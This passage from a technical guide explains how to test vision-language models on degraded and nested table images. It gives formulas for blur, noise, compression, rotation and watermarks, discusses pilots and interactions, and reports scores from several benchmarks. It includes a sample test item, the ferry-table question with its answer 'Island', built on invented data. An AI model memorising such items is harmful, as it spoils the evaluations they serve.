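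The tester then adds a watermark at a random position. With seed 4127, a letter lands on Island's figure. One reader types 36.1 and the other 86.1, so the tester regenerates the image. Seed 4128 puts the watermark mostly over the 2023 column, and both readers type all the evidence correctly. The finished record looks like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Source table | ferry-001.html, invented data |
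| Clean image | ferry-001-clean.png, 640 × 240 pixels |
| Degraded image | ferry-001-watermark.png, 640 × 240 pixels |
| Question | Of the routes with more than 35,000 passengers in 2024, which carried the fewest that year? |
| Answer | Island |
| Evidence cells | Header "2024"; labels North, Harbor and Island; values 38.6, 31.5 and 36.1; the note "passengers, thousands" |
| Degradation parameters | Watermark "COPY", opacity 0.4, letters 48 pixels tall, rotated 30 degrees, random position |
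| Random seed | 4128 (4127 rejected) |
| Legibility check | Two readers, all evidence correct, image kept |
| Software | Name and version of the rendering and image libraries |

The software version matters because the same seed can produce a different image after an update. For a table from a public source, the record should also include its exact source. Alonso and colleagues store the identifier of the original example and, for Wikipedia tables, the page and revision numbers, so anyone who doubts an answer can look up the original table.

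## Applying blur, noise, skew and watermarks in software

A tester can use software to degrade a clean table image by an exactly known amount. Most operations calculate a new brightness for every pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). In the formulas below, I(x, y) is the brightness at column x and row y of the clean image, and J(x, y) is the brightness at the same position in the degraded image. For a color image, the software repeats the calculation for red, green and blue. The worked examples use a table 2,000 pixels wide, with black digits 20 pixels tall on a white background and rows 40 pixels high.

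### Blur

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The mathematical name for this is convolution:

J(x, y) = Σ K(i, j) × I(x − i, y − j)

The sum runs over a small grid of offsets i and j. The weights K form the kernel and add up to 1. In Gaussian blur, they are proportional to exp(−(i² + j²) / 2σ²), so they fall off with distance in a bell curve of width σ. In Pillow, a common Python image library, the "radius" setting is σ, so a radius of 3 spreads each dot across about a dozen pixels.

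Motion blur instead averages pixels along a short line. If that line is horizontal and 5 pixels long, a black vertical rule one pixel wide becomes a gray band five pixels wide, and its contrast with the background falls from 255 to 51. Horizontal motion weakens the rules between columns and fills the gaps between neighboring digits, but leaves the rules between rows almost unchanged. Vertical motion weakens the rules between rows. Cheng and colleagues choose a random direction for each image. Their benchmark also includes glass blur, which shifts pixels by small random amounts before applying a Gaussian blur, to imitate a page seen through textured glass.

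The effect of a blur depends on its width relative to the size of the text. The strongest blur that Urbanski and Peters used was 7 pixels on pages at 300 dots per inch, where a ten-point digit is about 30 pixels tall. On the same page at 130 dots per inch, a 3-pixel blur would do about the same damage. Testers can make blurs comparable across resolutions by also reporting them as a share of digit height, which is 0.23 in both cases.

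### Noise

Gaussian noise adds a random number n to each pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ:

J(x, y) = clip(I(x, y) + n)

Clipping sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 255 to 255. Most pixels in a table image are close to pure white or pure black, so after clipping, noise can only darken the white ones and lighten the black ones. At σ = 25, the white background averages about 245 and the black text about 10, so the text becomes grainy and also loses about 20 levels of contrast.

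Papers use different scales for σ. Cheng and colleagues list values of 15, 25 and 35 out of 255. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), a robustness test on general images, uses 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, which correspond to 5.1, 15.3 and 25.5 out of 255.

Gaussian noise often does less harm than its appearance suggests, because it varies independently from pixel to pixel while a pen stroke or printed line covers many pixels. Shrinking the image also reduces the noise. If a service halves the image's width and height by averaging two-by-two blocks of pixels, the noise's standard deviation halves too.

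Shot noise simulates the random arrival of light at a camera sensor. It grows with brightness, so in a table it affects the white background more than the black text. Impulse noise turns random pixels fully black or white. At a rate of 1%, it changes about 40 pixels in a cell of 100 by 40, half of them to black. A decimal point in small type is only a pixel or two wide, so a black speck in the wrong place could change how a number is read.

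### Resizing and character height

Resizing an image by a factor s multiplies the height of every character by s and changes the size of any damage already in the image. Suppose a tester applies a 3-pixel blur to the example table, and the service then halves the image's width and height before the vision encoder processes it. The 20-pixel digits become 10 pixels tall and the blur becomes 1.5 pixels wide. The blur is still 15% of the digit height, but each digit now has a quarter as many pixels. A 3-pixel blur applied after the halving would be 30% of the digit height.

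Services shrink images by different amounts, so the same file can be a harder test for one model than for another. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) gives the resized dimensions of a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photo. By its figures, a digit 20 pixels tall in the original shrinks to about 11 pixels for Claude Sonnet 5.5. For GPT-6.1 Sol, it stays at 20 pixels under the default setting but shrinks to 9 under the "high" setting. Under the default setting, OpenAI's service rejects images that need more than 30,000 patches, such as a photo of 7,680 by 4,320 pixels. Testers should count these rejections separately from wrong answers.

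Vohra and Xu also measured how small text can be before models fail to read it. They printed random five-character codes at ten sizes on plain gray images and estimated the height of a capital letter at which each model read half of the codes exactly. The results, from November 2026, are in pixels of the original image:

| Model and setting | 1,024 × 768 | 2,048 × 1,536 | 4,096 × 3,072 | 8,000 × 6,000 |
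|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

Shrinking explains most of the increase for Claude. The researchers ran both Claude models under the lower size limit of earlier versions, which reduces each side of the largest image by a factor of 1.74. The smallest readable text was then 1.73 times as tall for Haiku and 1.78 times as tall for Sonnet. Shrinking can't fully explain the increase for Qwen3.8-27B, because its host keeps the three smaller images at full size and the smallest readable height still rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels.

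Tables need larger text than these figures suggest. A red ring marked each code, so the models didn't have to search for it. Reading half the codes correctly would also be a poor result for a balance sheet. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) compares recognizing text with using it to answer a question. As character height rose from 9 to 15 pixels, recognition by Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) rose from 49% to 86%. But of the questions it could answer when given the text, it answered only 64% correctly at 15 pixels, and needed 24 pixels to reach 81%.

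Text needs to be larger when the blur is real. For *Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026), people filmed packages, books and other objects while walking backward, so that the same text shrank from one frame to the next. Models' reading began to degrade when the text was about 20 pixels tall, compared with about 5 pixels for clean digital text. Unless small type is part of the test, it is sensible to make the digits in the clean image at least 20 pixels tall at the size the model receives, because smaller text may already lower the clean score.

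The tester can simulate low resolution by shrinking the image and enlarging it again, which gives the degraded image the same pixel dimensions as the original. Pixelation does this with visible square blocks. With 4-pixel blocks, a 20-pixel digit is five blocks tall, just enough for the three bars and two gaps of an 8. With 8-pixel blocks, it is two and a half blocks tall, which is too few to show the gaps between the bars.

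### JPEG compression

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from broad to fine. It then divides the amount F of each pattern by a number Q and rounds the result:

stored value = round(F / Q)

Lowering the quality setting increases the values of Q, so more of the fine patterns round to zero. Digits depend on these patterns for their sharp edges, and strong compression surrounds the digits with faint ripples. Many programs also store color at half the resolution of brightness, which degrades red text in a colored header more than black text on white.

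JPEG blocks are always 8 by 8 pixels, so compression does more damage to small digits. A digit 20 pixels high spans three or four blocks vertically, while one 8 pixels high can fit inside a single block. Compressing a table image after shrinking it therefore does more damage than compressing it before.

JPEG compression had little effect in most tests. At a quality setting of 20, the Qwen3-VL models that Saxena and colleagues tested lost 0.3 points on average and the InternVL3.5 models lost 0.6, though most of the questions didn't depend on small text. Results varied more in *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026), which tests whether models can identify visual properties of text such as font and color. Compression lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score by 10.2 points, but a mild version raised GPT-5.2's from 53.5% to 61.8%. Because compression can change scores in either direction, testers should save every image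 in a lossless format such as PNG unless compression is the degradation being tested.

### Rotation

Skew moves each point (x, y) to a new position according to the angle θ:

x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ

y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ

A 2-degree rotation leaves every digit legible, but across 2,000 pixels it shifts a horizontal line by 2,000 × sin 2°, or about 70 pixels. If rows are 40 pixels tall, that is 1.75 rows, so someone reading straight across from a label on the left edge will end up almost two rows away from the correct cell.

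In this table, the shift stays below half a row only if the angle is less than 0.6 degrees. In a table 500 pixels wide, the same 2-degree rotation shifts a line by 17 pixels, which is less than half a row. Because the severity depends on the table's width as well as the angle, the tester should also report the shift in rows.

Rotation has two side effects that a paired design needs to control. First, a rotated table takes up more space. After a 2-degree rotation, a table of 2,000 by 1,000 pixels needs an image of about 2,034 by 1,070 pixels, or its corners get cut off. The tester can add a white margin to the clean image to give it the same dimensions. Second, the new pixel positions fall between the old ones, so the software averages neighboring pixels, which adds a slight blur. Rendering the table at twice the size, rotating it and then shrinking it reduces this blur.

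### Perspective tilt and warping

A photo taken at an angle makes the far side of a page look smaller. The formula for this is a homography:

x′ = (ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + 1)

y′ = (dx + ey + f) / (gx + hy + 1)

A perspective transform has eight numbers, which software can calculate from the positions of the image's four corners before and after the change. A tester therefore usually specifies only where the corners should go.

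If a and e are 1, h is 0.00025 and the other numbers are 0, with y measured from the near edge of the page, nothing changes at that edge. At y = 1,000, the denominator is 1.25, so the table is 80% as wide. Heights shrink more, to 64%, so the 20-pixel digits are about 13 pixels tall and the 40-pixel rows about 26. Severity therefore varies within a single image, and a question about a distant row is harder than one about a near row. These cases can be separated by recording the height of the evidence cells after the change.

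Urbanski and Peters tilted their pages in nine-degree steps, up to 63 degrees. They based the maximum on photographs of text in everyday scenes, such as signs. A page on a desk is usually photographed at a much smaller tilt, so a test using table images needs more of its levels at small angles.

Warping imitates curled or crumpled paper by moving each point a different distance:

x′ = x + s × u(x, y)

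y′ = y + s × v(x, y)

Here u and v are smoothed random patterns and s is the strength. Patterns that vary slowly across the page bend whole rows but leave the digits' shapes intact, while patterns that vary quickly deform the digits. Cheng and colleagues use strengths of 10 to 20 and Saxena and colleagues use 30 to 180, but neither group lists the smoothing width, so the two ranges can't be compared.

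### Watermarks

Software adds a watermark by alpha blending, which mixes the table with a second image W according to an opacity α:

J(x, y) = (1 − α) × I(x, y) + α × W(x, y)

Suppose a gray watermark with a brightness of 128 covers part of the example table at 30% opacity. The white background falls from 255 to 216.9, and the black text rises from 0 to 38.4. The contrast between them drops from 255 to 178.5, or 70% of its original value. A darker or lighter watermark at the same opacity would give the same contrast, because it adds the same amount of brightness to the text and the background.

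Black text with a contrast of 178.5 is still easy to read. The watermark's outline is probably a bigger problem. In this example the outline has a contrast of 38 against the white background, and where it crosses a digit it can look like an extra stroke. A darker watermark has a stronger outline but doesn't change the contrast of the text beneath it, so a tester should record the watermark's brightness as well as its opacity.

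The watermark's position matters at least as much. If a watermark covers a tenth of a table and each question depends on one cell, most questions will be unaffected, and the average loss will be small even if the covered cells are very hard to read. The tester can calculate how much of the evidence for each question the watermark covers and report the affected questions separately. Saxena and colleagues vary only the size of the watermark's letters, from 24 to 72 pixels. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions about images, Qwen3-VL-8B lost 2.8 points with the smallest letters and 4.0 with the middle size.

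### Which operations damage table structure

Few studies apply these operations to tables alone. Hamdi, Tamasna and Paquet (2026), in *DenTab*, did so with table images from French dental estimates, which models had to transcribe into HTML. The scores below are S-TEDS, a version of TEDS that compares the structure of two tables and ignores their text, in percent:

| Model | Original | Blur (2.5) | Downscaling (4) | Rotation (8°) | Occlusion (0.07) |
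|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B (2025) | 90.18 | 74.62 | 74.87 | 76.07 | 82.91 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 89.50 | 81.47 | 78.56 | 76.54 | 83.42 |
| Ministral-3-8B (2025) | 82.68 | 71.54 | 73.26 | 68.08 | 76.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 79.79 | 69.67 | 70.49 | 72.57 | 70.55 |
| Gemma-3-4B (2025) | 72.07 | 55.34 | 57.21 | 55.43 | 68.60 |

Rotating the images by 8 degrees lowered the models' scores by between 7 and 17 points. The typical image in this dataset is 1,240 pixels wide and 251 high, with five rows, so at that angle one end of a line sits about three and a half rows higher than the other. Blur and downscaling lowered scores by similar amounts. Nanonets-OCR2-3B, which specializes in documents, scored slightly higher than Qwen3-VL-8B on the original images but almost 7 points lower on the blurred ones.

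JPEG compression barely changed the scores, and Gaussian noise usually lowered them by only a few points. But S-TEDS measures only table structure, and misreading a 3 as an 8 doesn't affect it, so these results show only that the models still found the rows and columns. A tester who cares about the numbers in the table needs a score that includes them before dropping noise or compression from the test.

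Blur probably makes models lose table structure more by obscuring the text than by obscuring the lines between cells. In *Enhancing Table Recognition with Vision LLMs*, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2024) faded or removed the borders in table images and found little effect on the models of that time, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. But blur, overexposure and tilts of 20 and 40 degrees all lowered the scores.

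### Choosing types with a pilot

Each type of damage at each severity requires another full run of the test, so testers usually have to choose which to include. Cheng and colleagues chose by running a pilot with 18 candidate types of damage, six models and 100 questions. To put the candidates on a common scale, they used LPIPS, which passes two images through a neural network and measures the distance between the network's internal features for each. For each candidate, they searched for settings that gave LPIPS distances of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 from the clean image.

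They then calculated three numbers for each candidate from the retention r of each model at each severity:

- Mean relative drop = the average of 1 − r over all models and severities
- Separability = the average difference in r between two models, over all pairs of models and all severities
- Monotonicity = 1 − (number of steps up in severity at which r rises) / (total number of steps)

A high mean relative drop means that the damage makes the task harder. High separability means that it affects some models much more than others, and high monotonicity that more damage reliably leads to lower scores. These are the results for ten of the 18 candidates:

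| Candidate | Mean relative drop | Separability | Monotonicity | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 0.461 | 0.295 | 0.722 | No |
| Glass blur | 0.445 | 0.258 | 0.667 | Yes |
| Elastic warping | 0.310 | 0.211 | 0.889 | Yes |
| Motion blur | 0.292 | 0.313 | 0.611 | Yes |
| Defocus blur | 0.269 | 0.207 | 0.778 | No |
| Color shift | 0.230 | 0.112 | 0.833 | Yes |
| Snow | 0.217 | 0.211 | 0.778 | Yes |
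| Slight rotation | 0.142 | 0.087 | 0.611 | No |
| Gaussian noise | 0.119 | 0.205 | 0.611 | No |
| Moiré | 0.047 | 0.131 | 0.722 | No |

Color shift moves the red, green and blue layers of an image apart by a few pixels. Moiré is the pattern of wavy stripes that appears when someone photographs a screen.

The researchers excluded pixelation as unreadable but kept glass blur, which had almost the same mean relative drop in scores. Human readers have to check whether an image is unreadable or just hard, because scores alone can't distinguish the two. From the remaining candidates, the researchers picked five that also differed from one another. They chose color shift and snow over defocus blur, although defocus blur lowered scores more than either.

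The pilot was small enough for chance to matter. Six models tested at four severities give 18 steps from one severity to the next, so motion blur's monotonicity of 0.611 means that scores rose at seven of those steps as the blur got stronger. For a model that answers 50 of the 100 questions correctly on clean images, five more or fewer correct answers change retention by 0.10. Cheng and colleagues tested how stable their choice was by drawing 1,000 new samples from the same 100 questions and repeating the selection for each. Elastic warping was among the final five in 98.4% of the samples, color shift in only 44.2%, and slight rotation and moiré in 2.2% each.

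Both are common in real captures, which is a good reason to include them in a table test. The pilot's questions covered many kinds of text-rich images, but rotation matters more in a wide table, where the reader has to follow a row across the page. LPIPS may also have kept the pilot's rotations small, because it compares images position by position and even a slight rotation counts as a large change. The paper lists rotations of 2, 4 and 6 degrees, but not which angles matched the four LPIPS distances in the pilot.

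Finding a weak effect is also useful. If rotating tables by 2 degrees doesn't reduce a model's accuracy, its users don't have to straighten scans that are skewed by that much. For most purposes, it makes more sense to test the kinds of damage that users' images actually have, and to use a pilot only to set the severities.

Selecting for separability also favors the types of damage on which the pilot models differ most. Five of the six pilot models appear in the benchmark's final results, so the differences between those five are likely to look larger than they would if the types had been chosen for realism. Using other models for the pilot would avoid this.

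### Visible severity is a poor guide to difficulty

How damaged an image looks to a person may not predict how hard it is for a model. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena and colleagues applied 49 types of change to general images. They used 42 of them at three severities and the other seven, such as flipping, at a single setting, for a total of 133 settings. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, nine open models lost 8.1 points on average under the mildest glass blur. Darkening the images to a tenth of their brightness lowered scores by only 1.6 points. A later version of the paper covers 15 models, including GPT-5.4-mini, and reports the same loss of about 8 points for mild glass blur.

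Degradations with the same severity label can lower scores by different amounts, partly because researchers set the "mild" and "severe" levels for each type separately. But Cheng and colleagues matched their candidates by LPIPS and still found that glass blur lowered scores about eleven times as much as fog did. Most of a table image is empty background, and fog changes all of it while leaving the digits readable. Glass blur mainly changes the edges of the strokes, which distinguish one character from another.

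Even within one type of damage, more damage didn't always mean lower scores. Saxena and colleagues counted a violation whenever a model's score dropped more at one severity than at the next one up. This happened in 30.2% of model and damage type combinations on MMBench, and in 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. They argue that these violations reflect real model behavior because each image's damage was fixed. But they tested only 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro. Many of the milder settings lowered scores by less than a point, so a handful of different questions could have reversed their order.

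Glass blur lowered MMBench scores less as its severity increased. The Qwen3-VL models lost 7.0 points at the lowest severity, 5.6 at the middle one and 4.1 at the highest, and the InternVL3.5 models showed the same pattern. The paper lists only one setting for glass blur, the width of its Gaussian blur. If the random shifting of pixels stayed the same at each severity, a wider blur may have smoothed over the jagged edges that the shifting left.

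Enlarging images by a factor of six caused the largest losses, up to 34 points. Enlarging doesn't remove any detail, so the cause must lie in how the models process the result. The researchers blame artifacts from the resizing. Alternatively, some models may find very large images harder even without artifacts, as Vohra and Xu's results for Qwen3.8-27B suggest.

None of these images were chosen for their tables, so the exact numbers won't carry over. But three evenly spaced settings may not give three evenly spaced levels of difficulty. A better method is to pilot five or six settings of each degradation type on tables, then keep one where scores begin to fall, one where people can only just read the evidence, and one in between. If scores don't fall at any legible setting, the tester should report that too.

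### Combining several kinds of damage

A phone photo may be tilted, blurred, noisy and compressed all at once, and the combined loss isn't always the sum of the separate ones. Cheng and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.1 on 482 questions about documents, receipts, signs and other text, on which its clean accuracy was 61.62%. They applied five types of damage at medium severity, alone and in all ten possible pairs, and calculated a ratio for each pair:

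ratio = points lost under the pair / sum of the points lost under each type alone

A ratio of 1 means that the losses simply add up, and a higher ratio means that the two types make each other worse. Six of the pairs show the range:

| Pair | Points lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Pixelation + snow | 12.66 | 1.91 |
| Elastic warping + snow | 5.81 | 1.47 |
| Color shift + snow | 9.23 | 1.08 |
| Color shift + pixelation | 6.23 | 0.86 |
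| Elastic warping + pixelation | 1.87 | 0.69 |
| Elastic warping + glass blur | 1.87 | undefined |

GPT-5.1 answered about 61 fewer questions correctly with pixelation and snow combined, while the separate losses add up to about 32. This is a large difference, and it makes sense that a model has more trouble with a partly covered character when the visible part is coarse. Smaller ratios of combined to separate losses are less reliable. Elastic warping and pixelation led to nine more wrong answers together and 13 separately, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding glass blur to color shift and snow reduced the loss from 9.23 points to 7.89.

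Glass blur alone did not reduce GPT-5.1's performance in this experiment, although it had the second-largest effect in the selection pilot. The two tests used different models, images and methods of setting severity. A tester can't safely assume that a degradation will have the same effect in another study, and this experiment didn't include any tables.

Testing every combination is impractical because eight degradation types at three severities make 24 single conditions but 252 pairs. Giving each image a random mixture, as the 2025 benchmark MirageTVQA does, keeps the number of images low but makes it hard to tell which type caused a drop in performance. A practical compromise is to test each type alone and add two or three fixed combinations that imitate real sources, such as rotation, noise and compression for an office scan. If the combinations use the same settings as the single conditions,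 the tester can calculate the ratio for tables.

### Recording the order and the random seeds

Applying the same operations in a different order produces a different image. *Which Source Wins?* (2026), which tests how models weigh an image against conflicting text, gives a full recipe. One of its degradation levels applies a Gaussian blur with a radius of 2, then adds noise with a standard deviation of 15. In the reverse order, the blur would average out most of the noise, reducing its standard deviation to about 2.

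The recipe's strongest level applies a blur of 3, then noise of 25, then a contrast factor of 0.7. Because the contrast is reduced last, the noise falls to 17.5 as the text fades. Reducing the contrast before adding the noise would keep the noise at 25 and make the fainter text harder to read. To imitate a phone photo, the tester should apply the effects in the order they occur: perspective tilt from the camera's position, blur from the lens, noise from the sensor, and compression when the phone saves the file.

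Random operations also need a seed for each image. *Which Source Wins?* uses 42 + i for image number i, and Saxena and colleagues use (1234 × 1000003 + i) mod 2³². With either formula, every model receives the same damaged images, while the noise or the position of a mark still varies between images. Calculating the seed from a permanent image name is safer than using the image's place in a list, because deleting an image from the list would change the damage on all the images after it.

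The random seed should stay the same across all severities of one degradation type. If a watermark moves whenever its opacity increases, a drop in accuracy may come from its new position. Even with a fixed seed, the score depends partly on luck, since a watermark may happen to miss most of the evidence. Repeating one condition with three to five seeds shows how large this effect is. The tester should also keep the PNG files, in case a later software version draws them differently.

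## Testing merged and nested cells separately from image quality

Software can add blur to any table image, and the tester can undo it by going back to the clean file. Nested cells are part of the table's layout, so they remain even in a perfectly sharp scan. WildStruct groups nested cells with blur and watermarks under one name, so a low score doesn't show whether the user needs better scans or a model that is better at following headers. To find out, a tester has to vary layout and image quality independently.

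### Merged cells, multi-level headers and tables within cells

A merged cell spans several rows or columns. A multi-level header places headings above subheadings, usually with the help of merged cells, so a reader needs one heading from each level to know what a number means. The HTML below splits the earlier ferry figures into summer and winter (again invented data, in thousands of passengers):

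```html
<table>
  <tr>
    <th rowspan="2">Route</th>
    <th colspan="2">2023</th>
    <th colspan="2">2024</th>
  </tr>
  <tr>
    <th>Summer</th><th>Winter</th>
    <th>Summer</th><th>Winter</th>
  </tr>
  <tr>
    <td>North</td>
    <td>24.8</td><td>16.4</td>
    <td>22.1</td><td>16.5</td>
  </tr>
  <!-- rows for Harbor and Island -->
</table>
```

The attribute `colspan="2"` stretches "2024" across two columns, and `rowspan="2"` stretches "Route" down two rows. Two columns have the heading "Summer", so a reader who looks only at the lower header row can't tell them apart.

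HTML markup can also specify which columns a heading covers. W3C's *Tables with Irregular Headers*, a tutorial from the web's main standards body, recommends `scope="colgroup"` for a heading that spans a group of columns. An image contains no such information, so a model has to use the ruling lines, the spacing and the heading's position to work out which columns "2024" covers.

Rows can have levels too. *RealHiTBench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 708 complex tables, describes two common forms. Some tables have a large merged cell on the left that covers several rows of subcategories. Others indent the subcategories within a single column, so the only visible sign of the hierarchy is a narrow strip of white space.

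A table within a cell adds a whole second grid. If the ferry table had a "Fares" column, the cell for North could look like this:

```html
<td>
  <table>
    <tr><td>Adult</td><td>4.50</td></tr>
    <tr><td>Child</td><td>2.25</td></tr>
  </table>
</td>
```

The meaning of "nested" varies between benchmarks. Wu and colleagues use "nested sub-tables" for sections of a table separated by full-width cells. In one of their examples, a table of how parents spend their time has several such sections, including one for children under 18. The correct total for all the children comes from that section alone, so adding up the whole table gives the wrong answer. Two benchmarks may therefore both report scores for "nested" tables even though the tables have little in common.

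### Matching each nested table with a flat one

Comparing nested tables with unrelated damaged ones reveals little about either problem. In *From Diagnosis to Correction*, Xiao, Qu and colleagues (2026) collected 916 images of real tables and tagged each with only its main problem. Seven of the eight models they tested transcribed the tables with irregular structures less accurately than the degraded ones. MinerU2.5-Pro, the best overall, had a TEDS of 82.26 on the irregular tables and 84.92 on the degraded ones. But the two groups contain different tables, only 52 irregular and 66 degraded, which the researchers chose to target failures they had already seen in four models. Because a table that is both blurred and irregular gets only one tag, the benchmark also can't show whether the two problems make each other worse.

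It is better to make a flat version of each nested table. *QUIETT* (2026), a method for rewriting tables so that language models can reason about them more easily, joins the levels of a header into one column name, such as "eastern ontario / french-language workers". The same step turns the ferry table into this:

| Route | 2023 summer | 2023 winter | 2024 summer | 2024 winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
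| North | 24.8 | 16.4 | 22.1 | 16.5 |
| Harbor | 10.3 | 7.6 | 19.2 | 12.3 |
| Island | 18.1 | 8.3 | 23.9 | 12.2 |

If a merged label covers several rows, the script repeats it in each row. If a cell contains a table, the script gives each inner entry its own column, such as "adult fare" and "child fare". W3C's *Tables with Multi-Level Headers* suggests splitting a complex table into several smaller ones, which may well help human readers. The smaller tables would be a poor match here, because the model would first have to find the right one.

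The flat and nested images should be as similar as possible. If the flat header has a line break after the year, both headers are two lines tall and every number can stay in the same place. A watermark with the same seed then covers the same data cells in both. The headers still differ because the flat version prints "2024" twice and the nested version prints it once, so a watermark that hides one "2024" does more harm to the nested table. This is a real weakness of nested headers, but a tester who wants to exclude it can keep the watermark away from the header.

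The question has to work for both versions without repeating either header's wording. "Which route carried the most passengers in the summer of 2024?" does this. The answer is Island. North led in the other three columns, so a model that reads the wrong column will answer incorrectly.

Other researchers have used matched versions of tables to study how presentation affects accuracy. *Same Content, Different Representations* (2025) kept the information in text tables constant while changing them from a structured to a semi-structured form, and found a large effect. *TABVERSE* (2026) also used images, rendered from HTML, LaTeX and Markdown versions of the same tables. Scores on its 700 questions were generally similar across the three kinds of image, so rendering everything from HTML is probably safe.

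### Crossing layout with image quality

The tester then applies the same damage to both versions, which gives four images for each question. Suppose a model gets these results (the numbers are invented):

| Layout | Clean | Degraded | Points lost | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 80% | 74% | 6 | 0.925 |
| Nested | 70% | 54% | 16 | 0.771 |

If the effects of nesting and damage simply added up, the damaged nested tables would score 64%, which is 6 points below the clean ones. They score 54%, so nesting adds 10 points to the loss. Statisticians call this an interaction:

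interaction = (nested clean − nested degraded) − (flat clean − flat degraded) = 16 − 6 = 10 points

The four scores show that, of the 26 points lost between the clean flat tables and the damaged nested ones, 10 come from nesting alone, 6 from damage alone and 10 from the combination. A tester who had only those two sets of tables might blame the whole drop on the damage.

Retention is a useful check because the nested tables start from a lower score. If they kept 92.5% of their clean accuracy, as the flat tables did, they would score about 65% (70 × 0.925). Their actual score, 54%, is well below that too.

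Some interaction is likely simply because a nested table gives the model one more heading to read. Suppose a flat question requires three correct readings (row label, column header and value), a nested question requires four, and damage affects each reading independently and equally. If retention over three readings is 0.925, each reading survives with probability 0.925^(1/3), or 0.974. Over four readings, retention is 0.974⁴, or about 0.90, which puts the nested score at 63%. The extra heading would therefore explain only a small part of the interaction in this example. The rest would need another cause, such as blur hiding the line between the "2023" and "2024" headings.

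Measuring an interaction takes many questions because it is a difference between two differences. Suppose damage turns 20% of the nested answers from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, and the corresponding figures for the flat answers are 9% and 3%. If the changes in the two versions are unrelated, the 10-point interaction has a margin of error of about 7 points with 240 questions and below 4 points with 1,000. Crossing both layouts with all 15 conditions from the earlier example would take 7,680 images for 240 tables, so it makes sense to test only two or three conditions and use more tables.

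The model also has to do reasonably well on the clean nested tables, or its accuracy can't fall much when the images are degraded. *Hierarchical structure understanding in complex tables with VLLMs* (2025) tested four open models on images of tables with header hierarchies. With a basic prompt, they averaged 52.7% on questions about subheadings and 40.5% on questions about values. On the value questions, the largest model, Gemma (27 billion parameters), scored 51.0% and the smallest, Granite (2 billion), scored 27.3%, so blur could lower Granite's score by at most 27.3 points.

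Headers seem to be the main reason nested tables are hard even without damage. *Q&A on Any Spreadsheet Requires Interpreting Its Grid Structure* (2026) compared its strongest baseline with a system that was given the correct role of each cell, such as first-level or second-level header. This information raised people's average rating of the answers from 3.12 to 4.27 on spreadsheets with nested headers, but only from 3.82 to 3.92 on flat ones. These models read text, so the headers caused difficulty even when every character was legible.

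Testers can also rearrange a table to check whether a model follows the headers or relies on position. Wu and colleagues swap parts of a complex table and ask the same question about both versions. In the ferry table, the tester could move the two 2024 columns, with their headings, to the left of the 2023 columns. The correct answer is still Island, so a model that gives it for only one arrangement isn't reliably reading the headers.

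### TableVista

TableVista varies both layout and image quality. Yang and colleagues began with about 100,000 candidate questions from 14 public datasets. GPT-5 labeled each table's layout and the reasoning each question required, and 12 graduate students checked the labels. The researchers selected 3,000 questions, reworded 2,264 of them and replaced the other 736 with new questions that take several steps. They then made ten images for each question, 30,000 in all, and tested 29 models.

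The questions fall into five structural types. The scores below are percentages of correct answers on clean images in the style of a web page:

| Structural type | Questions | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen2.5-VL-72B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple grid | 300 | 73.0 | 52.3 |
| Table with accompanying text | 300 | 86.7 | 58.3 |
| Complex: multi-level headers or merged cells | 1,000 | 81.7 | 59.7 |
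| Long table | 700 | 68.9 | 52.1 |
| Two to five related tables | 700 | 61.3 | 53.1 |
| All | 3,000 | 73.6 | 55.5 |

These scores come from direct-answer prompting, in which the model gives only its answer. The models score much higher when they are allowed to reason in writing first.

The paper's abstract reports a pronounced drop on complex layouts. GPT-5.4 showed this drop on long tables and groups of tables. But it scored almost 9 points higher on tables with multi-level headers or merged cells than on simple grids, and 23 of the 29 models scored higher on them too. Merged cells are unlikely to make a table easier to read, so the questions about simple grids were probably harder.

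The way the researchers chose the questions could have caused the 9-point gap. Within each structural type, they favored the questions that needed the most reasoning. They needed only 300 questions about simple grids but 1,000 about complex tables, so if they had a large supply of simple tables, they could be much more selective with them. Difficulty affects the scores far more than layout does. GPT-5.4 got 93.6% of the easy questions right and 47.0% of the hard ones, so replacing easy questions with hard ones in 19% of the simple set would be enough to produce the gap. A matched design avoids the problem because it uses the same question for the flat and nested versions of a table.

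### Scores on the ten versions

The first four versions are clean and differ only in style. The next four start from the web version, and in the last two the question is part of the image:

| Version | What changes | GPT-5.4 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Looks like a Wikipedia table | 73.6 | 55.5 |
| LaTeX | Looks like a table in a scientific paper | 72.2 | 54.5 |
| Excel | Looks like a spreadsheet | 71.9 | 54.5 |
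| Custom | One of ten themes with other fonts and colors | 72.0 | 55.0 |
| Noise | Speckle, lower resolution, tilt and watermarks in random combinations | 70.8 | 51.1 |
| Structural noise | Faded gridlines and warping | 70.4 | 54.4 |
| Split | The table in separate blocks | 68.8 | 50.5 |
| Masked | Some cells hidden, but none that the answer requires | 84.8 | 71.3 |
| Screenshot | Question, context and table in one image | 69.4 | 57.4 |
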